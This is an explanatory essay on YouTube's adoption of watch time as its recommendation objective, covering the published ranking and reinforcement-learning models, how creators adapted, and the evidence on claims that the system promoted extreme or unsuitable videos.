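Most of the staff thought the goal was impossible, and some thought so much video would "break the internet". By the time Wojcicki took over in February 2014, growth was well below the necessary rate. Goodrow, who had told Mehrotra he would resign if they missed the deadline, showed her 46 slides on how far behind they were. Google's server group wanted to renegotiate the network capacity it had reserved for YouTube through 2016. Wojcicki asked for three more months, and by then growth had improved enough to defend the plan.

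Many people in Google Search remained openly skeptical of the watch-time goal. Wojcicki supported it but called it "a religion at YouTube", and she feared that such a black-and-white goal could do harm if nobody managed it carefully. She noted that total watch time is the number of daily viewers multiplied by the average time each one spends. Growth in either counted toward the target, but she preferred to find new viewers because the company's research showed more room for growth there than in getting teenage boys to watch twice as much.

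The goal changed how YouTube made decisions. Engineers measured how every change affected watch time, and any change that might reduce it needed agreement across the company. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube uses such company-wide metrics in most business and technical decisions, including how it pays its staff.

YouTube did accept some short-term losses in watch time. It stopped recommending tabloid-style videos such as "World's Worst Parents", whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on a stove. After three weeks, the policy had reduced watch time by half a percent. After three months, watch time in the affected group was higher than before, which Goodrow attributed to people finding more satisfying videos.

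Progress in the final year, 2016, came from changes that added as little as 0.2% to watch time. Engineers found around 150 of them. If each had added exactly 0.2% and none had overlapped, together they would have added about 35%. Viewing still lagged behind the target in July, when people were outdoors, and recovered in September. One Monday that autumn, Goodrow saw on his graph that daily viewing had passed a billion hours over the weekend.

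YouTube announced the milestone the following February in Goodrow's post *You know what's cool?* (2017). He wrote that the billion hours a day represented people's "enjoyment" of the videos. The chapter for Doerr's book is more cautious. It describes watch time as the best measure available in 2013, then raises the question of which of two ten-minute viewings made the person happier, which watch time cannot show.

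### How creators adapted

People who relied on misleading thumbnails lost out first. Goodrow told Business Insider that some called YouTube to say the site must be broken. One had given up his job to make such videos and said he could no longer pay his mortgage. In September 2012, YouTube let more of its partners upload their own thumbnails. The company now expected ranking by watch time to discourage misleading ones, because a video that people clicked and quickly abandoned would become less prominent.

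YouTube had promised in its March announcement that it didn't matter whether a video lasted one minute or one hour, but this was only partly true. A one-minute video can keep somebody for one minute at most, and adds more watch time only if it leads them to other videos. The time spent on a video is its length multiplied by the share that people watch, so lengthening it increases watch time as long as the share doesn't fall too far. If viewers watch 60% of a five-minute video, they stay for three minutes. They would stay longer for a ten-minute version if they watched more than 30% of it. YouTube correctly warned that longer videos have trouble holding people's attention, but many padded videos would still get more watch time than shorter versions.

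There is little evidence that videos got longer in the first year. According to Comscore, the average online video that Americans watched, across all sites, lasted 5.8 minutes in December 2011, 6.4 minutes in April 2012 and 5.4 minutes in December 2012. By 2015, top videos averaged 12 minutes on YouTube and 1.5 minutes on Facebook, according to a Tubular Labs analysis reported by Digiday. Without an earlier figure for YouTube, this comparison doesn't show whether its videos had become longer.

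Gaming channels did well. Comscore counted 340 million views for Machinima, a network of gaming channels, in December 2011 and 503 million a year later, while views on Google's sites as a whole fell by 40%. Machinima's viewers averaged 68 minutes a month, the most among the leading networks. Recordings of people playing video games suit a watch-time objective because they can be long and often continue in the next episode.

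Goodrow had expected music to benefit, but monthly time per viewer on VEVO, the largest music network, fell from 67 minutes to 38. VEVO's views fell by 28%, a smaller drop than the site's overall. Music videos may have been at a disadvantage because they end when the song does.

Factors other than ranking could explain either result. Networks could have grown by signing up more channels, and music fans could have moved to other services. Subscribers' share of gaming views also rose from 1% in 2011 to 9% in 2012, according to figures Google published for advertisers, and subscribers don't need a recommendation to find their favorite channel.

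Advertising gave creators another reason to make longer videos. When ads ran only before a video, a twenty-minute video earned its creator no more than a two-minute one. YouTube later allowed ad breaks in the middle of videos longer than ten minutes. According to ViewsGrowth, an unsigned history of the site, videos of ten minutes and one second became a recognizable format because they qualified for the breaks and also collected more watch time. ViewsGrowth dates the rule to between late 2012 and early 2013, but that date needs a better source.

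The ranking and the advertising rule should affect video lengths differently. Suppose a creator stretches a tutorial from 9:30 to 10:01 and viewers still watch half of it. Watch time per view rises by about 15 seconds, or 5%, which helps slightly in the ranking. The advertising rule makes a much bigger difference, because the video can now carry an ad break. A cluster of videos just over ten minutes long is therefore a sign of the advertising rule. A move from four minutes to eight would point to the ranking, because a video under ten minutes earns nothing extra under the rule. A creator who goes from eight minutes to fifteen gains from both.

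There is direct evidence that ranking mattered, at least in 2012. The creators in YouTube's August post lengthened their videos because they expected more watch time, and the post doesn't mention ad breaks. Comscore's counts don't show the loss of advertising that Goodrow's colleagues had feared. Comscore recorded 1.1 billion video ads on Google's sites in February 2012, 1.3 billion in April and 2.0 billion in December, while views fell. Part of that rise is seasonal, because December is a busy month for advertisers, but YouTube was clearly showing more ads per video watched.

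## Watch time inside the published models, 2016 to 2019

When YouTube switched to watch time in 2012, it gave creators its reasons but no formula. Google engineers described one four years later in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016). The paper presented a system of two neural networks, which are models made of layers of simple calculations with adjustable numbers. Together they had about a billion of these numbers, and the engineers trained them on hundreds of billions of examples. One network cut millions of videos to a few hundred candidates, and the other, the only one that predicted minutes watched, ranked them.

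### Predicting the next video

The candidate generator estimates which video, out of about a million, a person will watch next. It represents each video as a list of 256 numbers, called an embedding, and it computes a similar list for the viewer. The probability that the viewer watches video i is:

P(i) = exp(vᵢ · u) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ · u)

Here u is the viewer's embedding and vᵢ is the video's. The dot product vᵢ · u multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds the results, so it is large when they are similar. To compute u, the network averages the embeddings of up to 50 recent watches and 50 recent searches, then combines these averages with facts such as the viewer's location, device, age and gender. Training adjusts all the embeddings so that the video the viewer watched next gets a higher probability.

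A video that the viewer finished counted as a positive example. The engineers chose this label over likes or survey answers because they had far more viewing records, and for obscure videos they had hardly any explicit feedback. They acknowledged that they rarely knew whether users had been satisfied.

They also trained the network on views of videos that people found without YouTube's help, even on other websites, because new videos would otherwise rarely surface. They took the same number of examples from every user so that a small group of very active viewers could not dominate. Someone who watches ten hours a day adds ten times as much to total watch time as someone who watches one hour, but the two counted equally in training.

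Predicting the next video someone watched worked much better than predicting a randomly hidden video from the rest of their history. People watch series in order, so a viewer who has just seen episode four probably wants episode five. A model trained to predict randomly hidden videos also learns to suggest episode three to people who have already seen episode four.

The label was a proxy for a good recommendation, so more accurate predictions could also make the recommendations worse. If a person has just searched for Taylor Swift, the next video they watch is most likely to be one on the results page for that search. But a home page that repeated the results of people's last search did very badly, so the engineers gave the network the searches without their order.

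In offline tests, which use past records instead of live users, adding layers and more information about the viewer made the generator more precise. A version with no hidden layers performed about as well as YouTube's previous system. Covington and colleagues still relied on A/B tests for final decisions because live results did not always agree with offline ones.

### Turning minutes into odds

The engineers rejected click-through rate for the ranking network because it often promotes deceptive videos that people don't finish. They wanted to predict the expected watch time of an impression, which is zero if the viewer doesn't click.

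Their method adapts logistic regression, a standard way to predict yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks. The network computes a number z for each impression and converts it into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The odds, p / (1 − p), then equal eᶻ. In ordinary logistic regression, every impression has the same weight in training. According to the blog post *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, YouTube instead weighted each clicked impression by its watch time and gave every other impression a weight of one. A click followed by ten minutes of viewing therefore counts as much as ten clicks followed by one minute each.

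Suppose that the model has the same information about N impressions, that viewers clicked on k of them, and that they watched for T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ minutes. Write ΣT for the total. Training looks for the p that minimizes the weighted error:

L = −ΣT × log p − (N − k) × log(1 − p)

The error is smallest where its slope is zero:

ΣT / p = (N − k) / (1 − p)

Rearranging gives the odds that the network learns:

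p / (1 − p) = ΣT / (N − k)

The learned odds are total minutes divided by the number of impressions without a click. The engineers wanted total minutes divided by all impressions, m = ΣT / N. If c is the click-through rate, k / N, the learned odds are m / (1 − c). When clicks are rare, this is roughly m × (1 + c), which is close to m, so the network can output eᶻ as its estimate of minutes per impression.

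For example, compare two videos with 1,000 impressions each:

| | Video A | Video B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks | 100 | 20 |
| Minutes per click | 1 | 10 |
| Click-through rate | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| True minutes per impression | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Learned odds | 100 / 900 = 0.11 | 200 / 980 = 0.20 |

A model that predicts clicks would score A five times as high as B, but the weighted model scores B nearly twice as high as A.

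The approximation always overestimates average watch time, especially for videos with high click-through rates. This matters little when few impressions lead to clicks, as was true at YouTube, but at higher rates it could reverse the order of two videos. If 500 of 1,000 viewers click on a video and watch for two minutes each, the true average is 1.0 minute but the learned odds are 2.0. If 100 of 1,000 click on another video and watch for twelve minutes each, the true average is higher, at 1.2 minutes, but the odds are lower, at 1.33. Engineers could remove the error by adding a second copy of each clicked impression, labeled as unclicked and with a weight of one, which would make the denominator of the odds N.

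To test the ranking network offline, the engineers took pairs of impressions from the same page, one with a click and one without. If the network scored the unclicked video higher, they counted the clicked video's watch time as mispredicted. A model with no hidden layers mispredicted 41.6% of watch time, and one with three hidden layers mispredicted 34.6%. Giving clicked and unclicked impressions equal weight in training raised the error by 4.1%. Weighting clicked impressions by watch time therefore helped the network predict watch time, but because the test measures errors in minutes, it can't show whether people preferred the resulting list.

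This label is narrower than the longer viewing session that YouTube described to creators in August 2012, because T counts only the time spent on the clicked video. If the sleep meditation and the bicycle restoration from the previous section get equal numbers of clicks, the meditation ranks higher because people spend nine minutes on it and only three on the bicycle video. The label doesn't count the twelve minutes of bicycle videos that follow, though YouTube may have counted them elsewhere, for instance when its A/B tests measured total watch time.

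### Counting what happens next

Reinforcement learning is one way to include the later minutes. In this branch of machine learning, a system takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and learns to choose actions that accumulate more reward over time. Chen, Beutel and colleagues applied it to one of YouTube's candidate generators in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2019). A separate model still ranked the candidates.

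The state is a list of numbers that summarizes what the viewer has done so far, and the network updates it after each event. The action is a video to recommend, out of millions. The engineers did not publish the exact reward, but it reflected several kinds of user activity, and a video that nobody clicked on received zero. They added up the rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

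The discount γ is a number between zero and one that makes later rewards count for less. The system's policy, π(a|s), is the probability that it recommends video a to a viewer in state s. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, adjusts the network in the direction that makes each past recommendation more likely, by an amount proportional to the total reward that followed:

change ∝ Rₜ × ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

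If the reward were minutes watched with no discount, the meditation would get credit for 10 minutes and the bicycle video for 15, so their order would reverse.

The textbook algorithm raises a video's score only if the video leads to more watch time than average, which matters because bicycle enthusiasts might have watched for 14 minutes anyway. In a single choice, the change in a video's score is proportional to π(a) × (R(a) − R̄), where π(a) is the probability of recommending the video, R(a) is the total watch time credited to it, and R̄ is the average total under the current policy. If other suggestions also lead to 14 minutes, the bicycle video gains only from the extra minute. This works only if the state describes viewers well enough to distinguish, for example, enthusiasts from occasional viewers. Otherwise, the videos that enthusiasts like will get credit for long sessions that would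 have happened without them.

### Learning from another system's choices

REINFORCE assumes that the system learns from the results of its own recommendations. But YouTube's training data came from older versions of the model and from other recommenders, some of which worked very differently. The logs recorded how people responded to the videos those systems recommended, but contained little data on videos they rarely chose.

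Chen and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulation of ten items whose rewards run from 1 to 10. The old policy, β, prefers the worst items. It recommends item 1 ten times as often as item 10. Without a correction, the new policy settles on probabilities proportional to reward times past frequency:

π(a) = r(a)β(a) / Σ r(a′)β(a′)

Item 10 has ten times item 1's reward, but the old policy chose it a tenth as often, so the new policy chooses both with the same probability, about 4.5%. The average reward rises from 4 under the old policy to 5.5 under the new one, but always choosing item 10 would give 10.

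The off-policy correction multiplies each example by π(a|s) / β(a|s). If the new policy recommends a video 2% of the time and the old systems recommended it 0.2% of the time, the video gets a weight of 10, which makes up for its scarcity in the logs. With this correction, the simulated policy finds item 10 regardless of which items the old policy recommended most often.

YouTube had not recorded β, and some of the other recommenders chose videos without randomness, so the engineers trained a second part of the network to estimate how often the mixture of old systems would have chosen each video in each state. A full correction would also multiply the ratios for every later recommendation, which makes the weights vary wildly. The engineers kept only the first ratio, accepting a small bias, and capped it at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148 in a live test, viewing time fell by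 0.52%, probably because the model learned too much from a few lucky results.

Another difficulty is that YouTube shows many suggestions at once. The corrected algorithm looks for the single best video and can put nearly all its probability there, even if a second video is almost as good. The top-K correction instead asks whether a video will appear somewhere on the page. If the system draws K videos independently and removes duplicates, the chance that video a appears is:

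α = 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ

To train for α instead of π, the engineers multiply each update by K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹. They used K = 16 in the main live test, which gives these values:

| Probability per draw, π | Chance of appearing, α | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 15.8 |
| 10% | 81% | 3.3 |
| 20% | 97% | 0.56 |
| 30% | 99.7% | 0.08 |

A good video that is unlikely to appear gets a large boost in probability. Once it is almost certain to appear, the boost nearly disappears, and other good videos can gain probability. The derivation assumes that people choose at most one video from the page and that each video's value doesn't depend on the others shown with it.

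### What the live tests measured

The engineers tested the changes one after another on YouTube:

| Change | Viewing time | Number of videos viewed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on some randomly varied recommendations | +0.07% | Not reported |
| Off-policy correction | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K correction | +0.85% | −0.16% |

For the first test, the engineers showed 5% of users partly random suggestions, drawn from videos the model already rated as likely, because purely random ones could have been inappropriate. The off-policy correction nearly tripled the share of candidates from outside the old model's top suggestions, so it reduced the tendency for popular suggestions to become more popular. These gains can't be added together because each test started from a different version of the system.

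Chen and colleagues took the 0.53% increase in videos viewed as a sign that people were "getting more enjoyment". This is weak evidence because views also rise when disappointed viewers have to click again, as YouTube had learned before 2012. With the top-K correction, people viewed slightly fewer videos but viewing time rose, and Chen and colleagues counted this as an improvement too. They describe their goal as long-term user satisfaction, but their main measure in the live tests was viewing time. Rewards based on predicted satisfaction appear in later papers.

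The tests also don't show whether looking further ahead helped. The old and new models in each test used the same reward function, so the 0.85% gain came from a better learning method. Measuring the effect of looking further ahead requires comparing a model that counts only the immediate response with one that also counts later visits.

### The value of a whole list

Ie, Jain and colleagues made that comparison in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019). They called their method SlateQ. A slate is a list of items that a person sees together. With 1,000 candidates and ten places, there are about 10³⁰ possible ordered slates, so no system could try each one and learn its value.

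SlateQ learns a value for each video and computes the value of a list from those. It assumes that a person chooses at most one item at a time, and that what happens afterwards depends only on that item. The long-term value of a list A for a viewer in state s is then:

Q(s, A) = Σ P(i|s, A) × Q̄(s, i)

P(i|s, A) is the chance that the viewer picks video i from this list. Q̄(s, i) is the engagement expected from video i if the viewer picks it, including engagement on later visits. The paper uses "engagement" as a general term that could cover several measures.

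The two parts can conflict, because an attractive video takes clicks away from the others in the list. One of the paper's examples, restated here in minutes, has three videos. Video A is twice as attractive as B or C and leads to 8 minutes of viewing, while B and C each lead to 10. Choosing nothing is as likely as choosing B. A list of A and B produces an average of ½ × 8 + ¼ × 10 = 6.5 minutes of viewing, while a list of B and C produces ⅓ × 10 + ⅓ × 10, or about 6.7. The best two-video list therefore leaves out the most attractive video, although A would be the best choice if the list had room for only one.

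A simple method that multiplies each video's attractiveness by its value and picks the highest scores would still include video A in the list. Ie and colleagues showed how to find the best list exactly, but they used the simple method in their live test, since a home page has to load within milliseconds.

The system learns Q̄ from pairs of consecutive visits. Suppose someone watches a brake tutorial for seven minutes and returns the next day to a home page with three suggestions. The model estimates their long-term values at 20, 10 and 5 minutes and the chances that the viewer picks each one at 50%, 30% and 20%, so the expected value of the second visit is 14 minutes. If the discount for a one-day gap is 0.9, the training label for the tutorial is 7 + 0.9 × 14 = 19.6 minutes. A model trained only on the immediate response would use 7. As training continues, the estimates for the second visit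 come to include the value of the third, and so on.

The live test ran on YouTube's home page for three weeks with a small share of users. The existing ranking model estimated immediate engagement and combined that estimate with other predictions, such as clicks. The engineers replaced it with an estimate of long-term engagement and left the other predictions, the input features and the network structure unchanged. Users of the new version spent significantly more time in their sessions throughout the test. The engineers published the increase only as a graph and gave no percentage in the text. The improvement was concentrated near the top of the list, where the first three places accounted for about 95% of engagement.

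This is the most direct evidence in these papers that planning ahead increased viewing on YouTube. The three models differ in how far ahead they look:

| Published model | What a clicked video gets credit for | Time covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking network, 2016 | Minutes spent on that video | One viewing |
| REINFORCE generator, 2019 | Rewards from that video and later ones | 4 to 10 hours |
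| SlateQ test, 2019 | Engagement on this visit and later visits | A fixed number of days, not published |

SlateQ can correct some faults of the 2016 label by accounting for later viewing. If a misleading video keeps people watching for eight minutes but annoys them so much that they stay away the next day, the 2016 label still counts the eight minutes as a success. SlateQ can learn that the video reduces later viewing. It can also learn to credit the first episode of a series for the later episodes people watch. But it can also credit a video for changing what a person wants to watch the next day.

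### Could the system profit from changing tastes?

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues argued that recommenders trained for long-term engagement have an incentive to change users' preferences. Some tastes are easier to satisfy because there is more content for them. People with a strong interest in one subject may also watch more than people with mild interests in several. If recommendations can shift viewers toward such preferences, doing so helps a system maximize future engagement, even if nobody intended this or wrote it into the code.

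A hypothetical viewer currently prefers cooking videos to recordings of video games. She watches cooking videos for six minutes a visit, and that never changes. She watches game videos for four minutes at first, but as she gets used to them, the time rises to five, six, seven and then eight minutes, where it stays.

| Visits counted | Minutes from cooking | Minutes from games |
| --- | --- | --- |
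| 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 18 | 15 |
| 5 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 60 | 70 |

A system that counts only the next visit recommends cooking, while one that counts ten visits recommends games, which bring fewer minutes now but more later. The size of the incentive therefore depends on how far ahead the system counts viewing and how fast tastes change. A limit of 4 to 10 hours leaves little time for a new taste to increase watch time, while a limit of many days leaves more.

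The change may be good for her, since people discover hobbies through recommendations. But the table would look the same whether she was glad she found the games or regretted it. Engagement measures count how much people watch with the tastes they have at the time, regardless of how they acquired those tastes.

In a simulation that Ie and colleagues ran before their live test, optimizing for engagement also improved the average quality of what users consumed. The simulated users had interests in 20 topics, and watching a topic could strengthen or weaken their interest in it. Six topics had mostly good items and fourteen had mostly poor ones. Good items made sessions last longer, so the recommender could increase engagement by steering users toward the better topics. Compared with random suggestions, a policy that considered only immediate engagement raised total engagement by 4.5%, and the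 best long-term policy raised it by 9.7%.

In that simulation, part of the benefit came from changing users' tastes. But the engineers had also set a user's satisfaction equal to the quality of the item and made satisfied users stay longer, so engagement rose with quality by design. On a real site, the same algorithm would still steer users toward the topics that keep them watching longest, which may not be the ones they value most.

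Carroll and colleagues ran their own simulation with a different model of how tastes change. The long-term recommender pushed users' preferences toward a single point. Optimizing only for immediate engagement reduced this problem but did not remove it. Both results depend on assumptions about how people change.

They proposed that companies predict such changes from past records before launching a recommender, and then penalize the suspicious ones. Engineers need a baseline they consider safe, such as the viewer's original tastes or an estimate of how those tastes would have developed with random recommendations. The penalty is the difference between the value of the chosen videos under the new tastes and their value under the baseline. In the example above, ten visits with games are worth 70 minutes under the viewer's new tastes, but only 40 under her original ones. Subtracting the difference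 of 30 lowers the score for games to 40, below the 60 for cooking.

This penalty would also discourage a recommender from introducing someone to a new interest that they would be grateful for. Carroll and colleagues accepted this drawback because they meant the method to be cautious. The method also infers tastes from choices, which requires assumptions about how people choose.

None of these papers tests for the effect on YouTube. The two Google papers from 2019 report how viewing changed in live tests, but not whether viewers' tastes changed or viewers moved toward more extreme videos, as press reports at the time claimed. Carroll and colleagues used simulated users and wrote in 2022 that the extent of harmful influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

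The SlateQ experiment had some of what such a test would need, because it compared a long-term recommender with a short-term one on real users for three weeks. Afterwards, engineers could have shown both groups identical lists and checked whether their choices differed. A difference would have been evidence that the recommender had changed what people wanted, but the engineers would still have had to ask users whether they welcomed the change.

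## What watch time was blamed for, and the evidence, 2015 to 2019

Critics later blamed the switch to watch time for promoting sensational, conspiratorial and extreme videos, as well as padded ones. They argued that such videos hold people's attention, so a system built to maximize viewing time would promote them. The accusation combines three claims, each of which could be true without the next: that YouTube recommended such videos, that its recommendations led people to watch more of them than they otherwise would have, and that the watch-time objective was the reason.

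### The accusation

Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, was among the first to gather data. He worked on YouTube's recommender in 2010 and 2011, and one of his main tasks was to increase the time people spent on the site, as he wrote in *The Toxic Potential of YouTube's Feedback Loop* (Chaslot, 2019). He knew the engineers' aims at first hand, but his work ended before the change of March 2012, so he studied the later system from outside.

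Chaslot wrote a program that searched YouTube for a name or a question and then followed the recommendations. In the version for the French presidential election that MediaShift (2017) described, the program followed the top three recommendations from each video for six steps, which can lead to 729 videos at the sixth step. It then listed the videos that YouTube had recommended most often. On the eve of the 2016 US election, according to The Markup (2022), Chaslot found that more than 80% of the recommended videos favored Donald Trump, whether the search was for "Trump" or "Clinton". When he asked whether the earth is flat or round, 90% of the recommended videos promoted the flat-earth theory. Responsible Intelligent Systems (2017), a blog at Utrecht University, reported the flat-earth result and attributed it to watch time.

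The numbers are good evidence that YouTube recommended such videos, but without a baseline they don't show whether it favored them. Goodrow wrote in his 2021 post for YouTube that people upload far more videos claiming the earth is flat than claiming it is round. If nine in ten videos on the subject promote the flat-earth theory, a recommender that picked among them at random would also reach 90%.

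The accusation reached a wide audience through *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, a New York Times essay by Zeynep Tufekci, who studies technology and society at the University of North Carolina. Tufekci (2018) wrote that after she watched videos of Trump rallies for an article, YouTube began to recommend and automatically play white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. On a new account, she watched videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders and soon got left-wing conspiracy theories. She also found that videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons.

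Tufekci did not think YouTube's engineers intended this. Google earns more from advertising the longer people stay, and she suggested that the algorithm had learned to recommend more extreme videos because they keep people there. She also argued that viewers' tastes adjust to what the site offers, as people's tastes adjust to sugary food. Carroll and colleagues simulated this kind of shift in tastes four years later.

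Her examples could also be explained by where the viewer starts, since most videos on a subject are more extreme than the mildest ones. Co-watching could strengthen the effect, because enthusiasts watch many videos about running and so account for many of the sessions that connect jogging with ultramarathons. A recommender that learned from clicks would pick up the same connections.

Some of the evidence Tufekci cited also came from Chaslot, who had helped The Wall Street Journal with an investigation that found YouTube often recommended far-right or far-left videos to people who watched fairly mainstream news. (Google had fired him in 2013, citing his performance. He maintained that he was fired for pushing too hard for changes.) In a separate test, Jonathan Albright, a researcher at Columbia University, searched for "crisis actor", a term from the conspiracy theory that survivors of a school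 shooting in Parkland, Florida, were performers. He followed the Up Next suggestions to a network of some 9,000 videos promoting this and related theories. The test shows how many such videos YouTube connected, but someone who searches for that phrase is already looking for the subject.

### Warnings inside YouTube

For a 2019 report, Mark Bergen of Bloomberg News interviewed more than twenty people who worked at YouTube or had recently left. The report also ran in the Daily Herald as *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*. His sources said YouTube's leaders were unable or unwilling to act on warnings because they feared reducing engagement. Some engineers called the problem "bad virality".

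Before he left Google in 2016, Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer, proposed that YouTube stop recommending videos that came close to warranting removal but leave them on the site. YouTube rejected the proposal, although by Goodrow's account it had kept racy and violent videos out of recommendations since 2011. In January 2019, it adopted much the same rule as the one Zunger had proposed.

Around early 2018, another employee grouped far-right videos into a hypothetical category and compared it with YouTube's real ones. Its engagement placed it among the site's most popular categories, alongside music, sports and gaming. Someone familiar with the executive team told Bergen they did not recall seeing this experiment. The result depends on which videos the employee included, and it doesn't show how people found them.

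In February 2018, a video claiming that the Parkland shooting survivors were crisis actors spread on YouTube's trending page. Policy staff suggested limiting the page's recommendations to vetted news sources, but managers refused. Bergen's source did not know why, but said YouTube was trying at the time to get people to watch more news videos.

YouTube also considered a plan, called Project Bean, to pay creators according to how many people watched their videos and for how long, even if no ads ran on them. The plan was meant to help creators whose subjects advertisers avoided, such as sex education. One person who worked on it thought it would probably have made Alex Jones, the conspiracy theorist behind Infowars, one of the highest-paid people on YouTube. Wojcicki presented the plan to Google's leaders in October 2017, and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, rejected it. Two people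 told Bergen that Pichai feared it would make filter bubbles worse, meaning that people would see even more of what they already believed. A third said the concern was that it would make payments too complicated.

A YouTube spokeswoman denied that the company put engagement above everything else. She said that since late 2016, the recommender had included a measure of "social responsibility" based on shares, likes and dislikes, and that the company later added satisfaction surveys. YouTube would not describe the measure in detail or say what effect it had.

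The interviews are good evidence that employees saw the problem and that some managers were reluctant to act. Five senior people who had left YouTube and Google in the previous two years said privately that they had left because of the failure to control extreme and disturbing videos. But none of this shows how often the system promoted these videos.

### The children's videos of 2017

In November 2017, a wave of press coverage forced YouTube to act against disturbing videos aimed at children. The worst case in Bergen's account was Toy Freaks, a channel on which a father posted videos of his two daughters, sometimes vomiting or in extreme pain. It had more than eight million subscribers and was reportedly among the hundred most watched channels on YouTube. YouTube removed it and, almost overnight, also removed thousands of other channels or cut them off from advertising, in what creators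 called "the Purge".

A former employee told Bergen that such videos had been an "open secret" in the company. Before YouTube launched its app for children, several people had argued that it should contain only hand-picked videos. They lost, and software chose the videos instead.

There is some evidence that the recommender showed unsuitable videos to children. Patrick Copeland, a former Google director, wrote that YouTube had recommended a sexually explicit cartoon clip to his daughter. A doctoral thesis, *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021), reported a "non-negligible chance" that the system would recommend inappropriate videos to the wrong audience. But researchers studied politics more. Of the 23 studies of problematic recommendations in *Systematic review*, which covers 2013 to 2021, nine dealt with extremist or radicalizing content and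 four with content unsafe for children.

According to Goodrow, YouTube began predicting in 2016 which videos showed minors in risky situations and removing those videos from recommendations. Toy Freaks still had a huge audience a year later. Either the software missed the channel's videos or viewers reached them without recommendations, as subscribers could.

Watch time is an especially poor measure of a video's value when the viewer is a small child. An adult who finds a video disturbing can close it, and YouTube records a short viewing, but a child may keep watching, and the data won't show that the parent would object. Clicks have a similar weakness, because a picture of a familiar cartoon character will attract a child whatever the video contains. The scandal therefore shows a danger of relying on children's behavior, but not that the change from clicks to watch time made things worse.

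### Do extreme videos hold attention better?

YouTube rejected the premise that extreme videos are more engaging. *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020) quotes Neal Mohan, the company's chief product officer, as saying "it is not the case that extreme content drives a higher version of engagement". Goodrow wrote in 2021 that the company had seen no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average. He gave the example that flat-earth videos get far fewer views than round-earth ones.

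Averages can't settle this, because the recommender makes a separate choice for each viewer. In this invented example, 100 people try two videos:

| | Conspiracy video | News report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes watched by each of 95 people | 0.5 | 4 |
| Minutes watched by each of the other 5 | 20 | 4 |
| Average minutes | 1.5 | 4 |

The news report is more engaging on average, but a system that predicts each person's watch time will recommend the conspiracy video to the five people who would watch it for 20 minutes. Goodrow also wrote that surveys showed borderline content to be satisfying to "only a very small portion of viewers", which fits this pattern. Mohan could therefore be right about the whole audience even if the critics are right about a minority of it.

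YouTube's most specific evidence concerns tabloid videos. Goodrow wrote in a post for YouTube that the company noticed sensationalistic tabloid videos on people's home pages in 2015 and took steps to demote them. Elsewhere in the post, he reported that demoting "salacious or tabloid-type content" had raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with having no limits. Wojcicki and Goodrow were probably describing the same policy in Doerr's book when they said that a policy lowered watch time by half a percent in its first three weeks before the trend reversed.

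The 0.5% figure means very little unless it comes from a comparison with similar users who kept the old recommendations. If watch time was growing by 50% a year, it would have risen by about 9% in two and a half months without any change of policy. Doerr's book refers to an "affected group", which suggests that YouTube did make such a comparison, but neither source gives the number of users or the margin of error.

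It is also unclear whether 0.5% was the average gain over the whole period or the gain at the end. Suppose watch time was 0.5% lower throughout the first three weeks. If the average for all eleven weeks was +0.5%, the last eight weeks must have averaged about +0.9%. But if watch time climbed steadily to +0.5% by the eleventh week, total viewing over the eleven weeks was still about 0.1% lower than it would have been. In both cases, an engineer who stopped the test after three weeks would have concluded that tabloid videos were good for watch time.

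The result supports YouTube because the company could get rid of the tabloid videos without losing viewing time over a few months. It also supports the critics, because the videos had increased watch time in the short run, and the ranking model that Covington and colleagues described in 2016 learned from minutes spent on a single video. A model of this kind would have tended to promote the tabloid videos, so people had to intervene with a separate rule.

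The result can't be assumed to hold for political extremism or conspiracy theories. Someone who clicks on a lurid story about bad parents may feel cheated and visit less often, while someone who comes to believe a conspiracy theory may visit more often. The 0.5% is also a total for many users, so viewing could have fallen among the people who liked the demoted videos most.

### Where the recommendations led

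The best-known individual story is Caleb Cain's, which Kevin Roose told in The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019). Cain, a college dropout from West Virginia with liberal views, was looking for help with depression when YouTube recommended a self-help video by Stefan Molyneux, a Canadian talk show host with an antifeminist agenda. Over the next two years, Cain moved on to videos by a circle of far-right creators. He watched nearly 4,000 videos in 2016, more than twice as many as the year before. He said he never accepted Holocaust denial or the idea of a white ethnostate, but he came to believe that Muslim immigrants threatened Western civilization.

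Cain gave Roose his YouTube history, a log of more than 12,000 videos and 2,500 searches. The log makes his case much better documented than most, but it starts in 2015, and he remembered first being recommended Molyneux in late 2014. It also omits the recommendations he ignored. In 2018, YouTube began recommending left-wing creators who argued against the far right in the far right's own style, and they helped change his mind again. The system apparently recommended political arguments because he watched them, whichever side they favored.

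YouTube officials told Roose that internal tests had found the opposite of radicalization, because people who watched one extreme video were, on average, recommended more moderate ones. They declined to share the data, and the test they described is too easy to pass. If a viewer has just watched a video rated 9 out of 10 for extremity, there is almost nothing more extreme to recommend. Recommendations that averaged 6 would count as more moderate, even if a typical video on the site rated 1. A better test would follow people who start with mild videos and compare what they are recommended with what they would have watched without recommendations.

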